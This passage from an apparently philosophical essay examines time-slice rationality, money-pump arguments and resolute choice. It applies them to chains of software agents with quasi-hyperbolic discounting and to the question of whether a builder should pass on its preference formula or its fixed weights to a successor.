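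Hedden generalises this to two claims about an agent at a single time, or time-slice. First, what the agent ought to believe doesn't depend directly on what it believes at other times. Second, it should treat its beliefs about its own past or future opinions the same way it treats its beliefs about other people's opinions.

He considers replacing identity with Parfit's relation of psychological connectedness and continuity, but finds no plausible formula for how far a later time-slice should follow an earlier one to which it is only partly connected. Any cut-off would be arbitrary. If two people merged, the resulting person might have to follow two predecessors who disagreed. A program that combined two versions might have the same problem. It is also unclear why psychological continuity should matter to whether a belief is true.

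Hedden can still criticise a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day with no new evidence. He holds that a body of evidence supports only one set of beliefs, so whenever two people, or two time-slices of one person, have the same total evidence and disagree, at least one falls short of ideal rationality. The physicist's fault is that he sometimes believes what his evidence doesn't support, not that he disagrees with himself. On this view, if a builder and its successor have the same evidence but different probabilities, at least one of them also falls short, whether they count as one agent or two.

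This argument is about belief. To extend the criticism to a choice between 10 units now and 15 later, we would have to claim that only one attitude to delay is rational, which is much harder to defend. Without that claim, two agents with quasi-hyperbolic weights can disagree even if each is rational at its own date.

In reply to Hedden, *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality includes at least one norm that applies across time, which is to fill in the details of one's own partial plans. A successor often has to fill in the details of its builder's plan, because the builder can't foresee everything. But the norm applies to the successor only if the builder's plan counts as its own, which brings back the question of identity. It also isn't clear that the norm would require the successor to carry out a plan it ranks below another.

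### The money-pump argument

A money-pump argument is meant to show that certain preferences are irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines it as an argument that an otherwise rational agent with those preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free. The agent must know in advance what choices it will face.

Suppose a chain is due to receive 10 units at date 1, and each agent applies the weights 1, 0.4 and 0.32 from its own date. The argument then goes as follows:

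1. At date 0, a trader offers to replace the 10 units with 15 at date 2, for a fee of 0.5. Agent 0 values the 15 units at 4.8 and the 10 at 4, so it pays.
2. At date 1, the trader offers to reverse the exchange for a fee of 1. Agent 1 values the 15 units at 6, and the 10 minus the fee at 9, so it pays too.
3. The chain again has its original 10 units, but it has paid 1.5 in fees.
4. An agent that pays for something it could have kept for free is irrational, if it knew what it would be offered.
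5. The two fees are losses to a single agent.
6. The preferences that led to both payments are therefore irrational.

The first step works only if Agent 0 is naive. If Agent 0 foresees the second exchange, it values paying the first fee at −0.5 + 0.4 × 9 = 3.1, less than the 4 it gets by doing nothing, so it refuses. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard money pump, and points out that losing to a trader who knows more than you do needn't be a sign of irrationality.

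### A pump that works despite foresight

*Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump that foresight can't stop, which relies on the exploiter's persistence. Gustafsson prefers one in which the agent pays at the first offer. We can apply it to Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A. Alex owns A, and a dealer plans to make him up to three offers:

- **First offer:** pay $1 to keep A and end the dealing.
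- **Second offer, if he refuses the first:** swap A for B.
- **Third offer, if he refuses the second:** swap A for C.

Alex would accept the third offer, because he prefers C to A. He foresees this, so at the second offer he would effectively be choosing between B and C, and he would take B. At the first offer, he is therefore choosing between A minus a dollar and B. He prefers A even at that price, so he pays $1 to keep a computer he already owns.

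Gustafsson favours this design because the trading ends once the agent pays. Other money pumps rely on the assumption that an agent would still trust itself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice.

A sophisticated chain with quasi-hyperbolic weights can lose in a similar way. Suppose it has a claim to 15 units at date 2, and a trader plans to offer Agent 1 an immediate 10 units for it. The trader will drop the plan if Agent 0 pays 0.5. Agent 0 predicts that Agent 1 would accept the swap, so it pays, just as the sophisticated chooser paid 0.5 for a lock. The chain keeps its claim but has lost 0.5 to avoid an offer that the trader introduced.

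One could object that Agent 0 chose well, because it could not make Agent 1 refuse the swap. Gustafsson accepts this kind of point about the first choice. He criticizes the structure of the preferences, which explains why Agent 0 could not get the free option.

That answer is more convincing for Alex than for the chain. Alex has the same cyclic preferences throughout. Agent 0 and Agent 1 each have a ranking without cycles, which a utility function can represent, and the free option is out of reach only because their rankings differ. Gustafsson also shows how to extend his pump so that an agent with cyclic preferences pays over $1 million for something it already had, whereas Agent 0 would pay at most 0.8 to keep the trader away. He thinks that any payment, however small, shows irrationality.

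*Money Pump with Foresight* questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational, even when the agent has cyclic preferences. A resolute agent would avoid exploitation, but rationality doesn't require resoluteness, so an agent might be exploitable without being irrational.

### Losses to different agents

In the first pump, the fees come to 1.5 units, but if Agent 0 and Agent 1 are separate, neither has lost that much. Agent 1's own choice gave it 9 instead of 6. Agent 0 made a bad forecast. Both still end up worse off than if neither had paid, since Agent 0 gets 3.1 instead of 4 and Agent 1 gets 9 instead of 10.

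Hedden argues that such a shared loss doesn't show irrationality, because separate people can also predictably end up with an outcome they all like less than another they could have reached. In his example, an earlier time-slice thinks a hypothesis would be 75% likely if certain evidence turned up. The later slice sees the evidence and puts the probability at 65%. Each accepts bets that look fair to it and come with a one-cent bonus, but together they lose almost $5 whatever happens. Hedden compares the two slices to the players in a prisoner's dilemma.

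Agents with direct altruism can face such a dilemma even if they share the same beliefs. Suppose Agent 0 and Agent 1 can each give up 1 unit so that the next agent gains 2. The table shows Agent 0's score, then Agent 1's.

| | Agent 1 gives | Agent 1 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 0 gives** | +0.04, +1.8 | −0.2, +2 |
| **Agent 0 refuses** | +0.24, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

Each agent does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Both therefore refuse, although both would prefer the outcome in which both give.

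Gustafsson rejects Hedden's comparison to a prisoner's dilemma for the money pumps he studies. A prisoner's dilemma requires players with different preferences, but Alex's time-slices all have the same ones. They also act in order and know what happened earlier, so they should be able to coordinate.

Neither reply works for the two altruistic agents. Having the same formula doesn't remove the conflict between them, since two prisoners who each want the shortest sentence for themselves also have the same formula. Acting in order doesn't remove it either, because once Agent 0 has given, Agent 1 already has its 2 units and does 0.2 better by refusing.

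Hedden argues that concern for a later self should appear in an agent's preferences, not in a separate rule against shared losses. The scores in the table already include Agent 0's concern for its descendants. This is a reply to the objection that the comparison with prisoners is unfair because they don't care about each other, while Agent 0 does care about Agent 1.

The losses can still give the chain's owner a reason to design the agents differently, since an owner who covers both fees in the first pump is 1.5 units poorer. In that sense the disagreement is a design fault, even if neither agent has reasoned badly.

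### Resolute choice

A resolute chain would defeat both pumps. If Agent 1 were sure to keep the claim to 15 units, for example, Agent 0 would have no reason to pay to prevent the trader's planned offer. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990, arguing that it can be rational for an agent to carry out a plan because it adopted the plan.

The defence is most persuasive when the earlier and later agents both gain. If Agent 0 gives only because it expects Agent 1 to give too, a resolute pair scores 0.04 and 1.8 instead of 0 each. The trader's offer is a harder case because only Agent 0 gains from resoluteness, while Agent 1 gives up 10 units for something it values at 6.

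Even when both agents gain, Agent 1 chooses after Agent 0 has given. The plan has left Agent 1 better off than having no plan would have, but Agent 1 is now choosing between 1.8 and 2. Gustafsson makes the same objection in general terms in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The benefit of having a plan may be a good reason to adopt it, but by the time the agent wants to depart from the plan, it can no longer choose never to have adopted it.

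Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent could be resolute and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments. The table applies the six accounts to an Agent 1 that could take 10 units now but has a plan to wait for 15.

| How Agent 1 would keep to the plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| It acts against its own preference | The preference already covers everything it cares about, so acting against it is irrational |
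| Adopting the plan changes its preferences | If it must change its preferences to avoid a loss, the original ones still seem irrational |
| Adopting the plan makes it unable to do anything else | An agent with a plan can normally still depart from it, and a way to prevent this would be an extra option, which might be costly |
| It has a second-order preference for being steadfast | This preference should already be part of its overall ranking |
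| It treats breaking the plan as part of the outcome | The mere fact of having made a decision gives it no reason to care about keeping to it |
| It follows the plan unless it prefers not to | This can settle a choice between unranked options, but Agent 1 does prefer to take the 10 |

The fifth objection is even stronger when Agent 1 is a separate program, because Agent 1 never made the decision. It may have other reasons to cooperate. For example, Agent 0 may have paid it, or it may care whether Agent 0's plans succeed. But these reasons affect how Agent 1 ranks its options, so if they are strong enough, it prefers to wait and doesn't need to be resolute.

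A builder can also make the second or third account true directly, by giving its successor different preferences or installing a lock. Agent 1 then keeps to the plan because of what Agent 0 did, not because of its own resolve. Gustafsson's objection to changing preferences also applies differently here, because Agent 0 keeps its own preferences and changes only its successor's. The need for a change is therefore a reason against copying the formula, but not obviously against the formula itself.

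### When concern for descendants causes the disagreement

Galperti and Strulovici note that people who argue for overriding others' choices for their own good usually treat inconsistency over time as a form of irrationality. They argue that this case is weaker if, as in their theorem, inconsistency can follow from caring directly about the welfare of every descendant. They also think it isn't obvious that consistency matters more than other features of these preferences, such as sensitivity to the welfare of future generations.

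An agent could become consistent by ceasing to care directly about anyone beyond its immediate successor, but that hardly seems to improve its reasoning. This gives some support to the view that the inconsistency is rational, but the theorem doesn't prove it, because good motives can produce preferences that work badly together.

The theorem also assumes that every generation applies the same formula, but a builder of software may be able to pass on its own fixed weights instead. Agent 1 would then make the transfer to Agent 2 that it otherwise refuses, and Agent 0 would gain 0.24 without buying a lock. If Agent 0 could pass on its weights for free, but instead passes on its formula and buys a lock for 0.1, it spends that 0.1 unnecessarily.

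Agent 0 has chosen a worse option by its own standard at a single date, so even someone who judges each time-slice separately, without adding up losses to different agents, can call the choice irrational. This criticism doesn't extend to Agent 1, which did not choose its formula and does what it ranks best when it refuses the transfer. It also doesn't apply to Agent 0 if a developer made the copy, if changing the weights takes more resources than the lock, or if Agent 0 judges Agent 1's welfare by whatever formula it gives Agent 1.

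Agent 0 may also have a principled reason to copy the formula. Inherited weights require Agent 1 to value its immediate successor's payoff, relative to its own, twice as highly as Agent 0 values Agent 1's. If Agent 0 thinks its formula is right for anyone in its position, it can let Agent 1 use the same formula and accept the loss of 0.24 to treat its successor as it treats itself.
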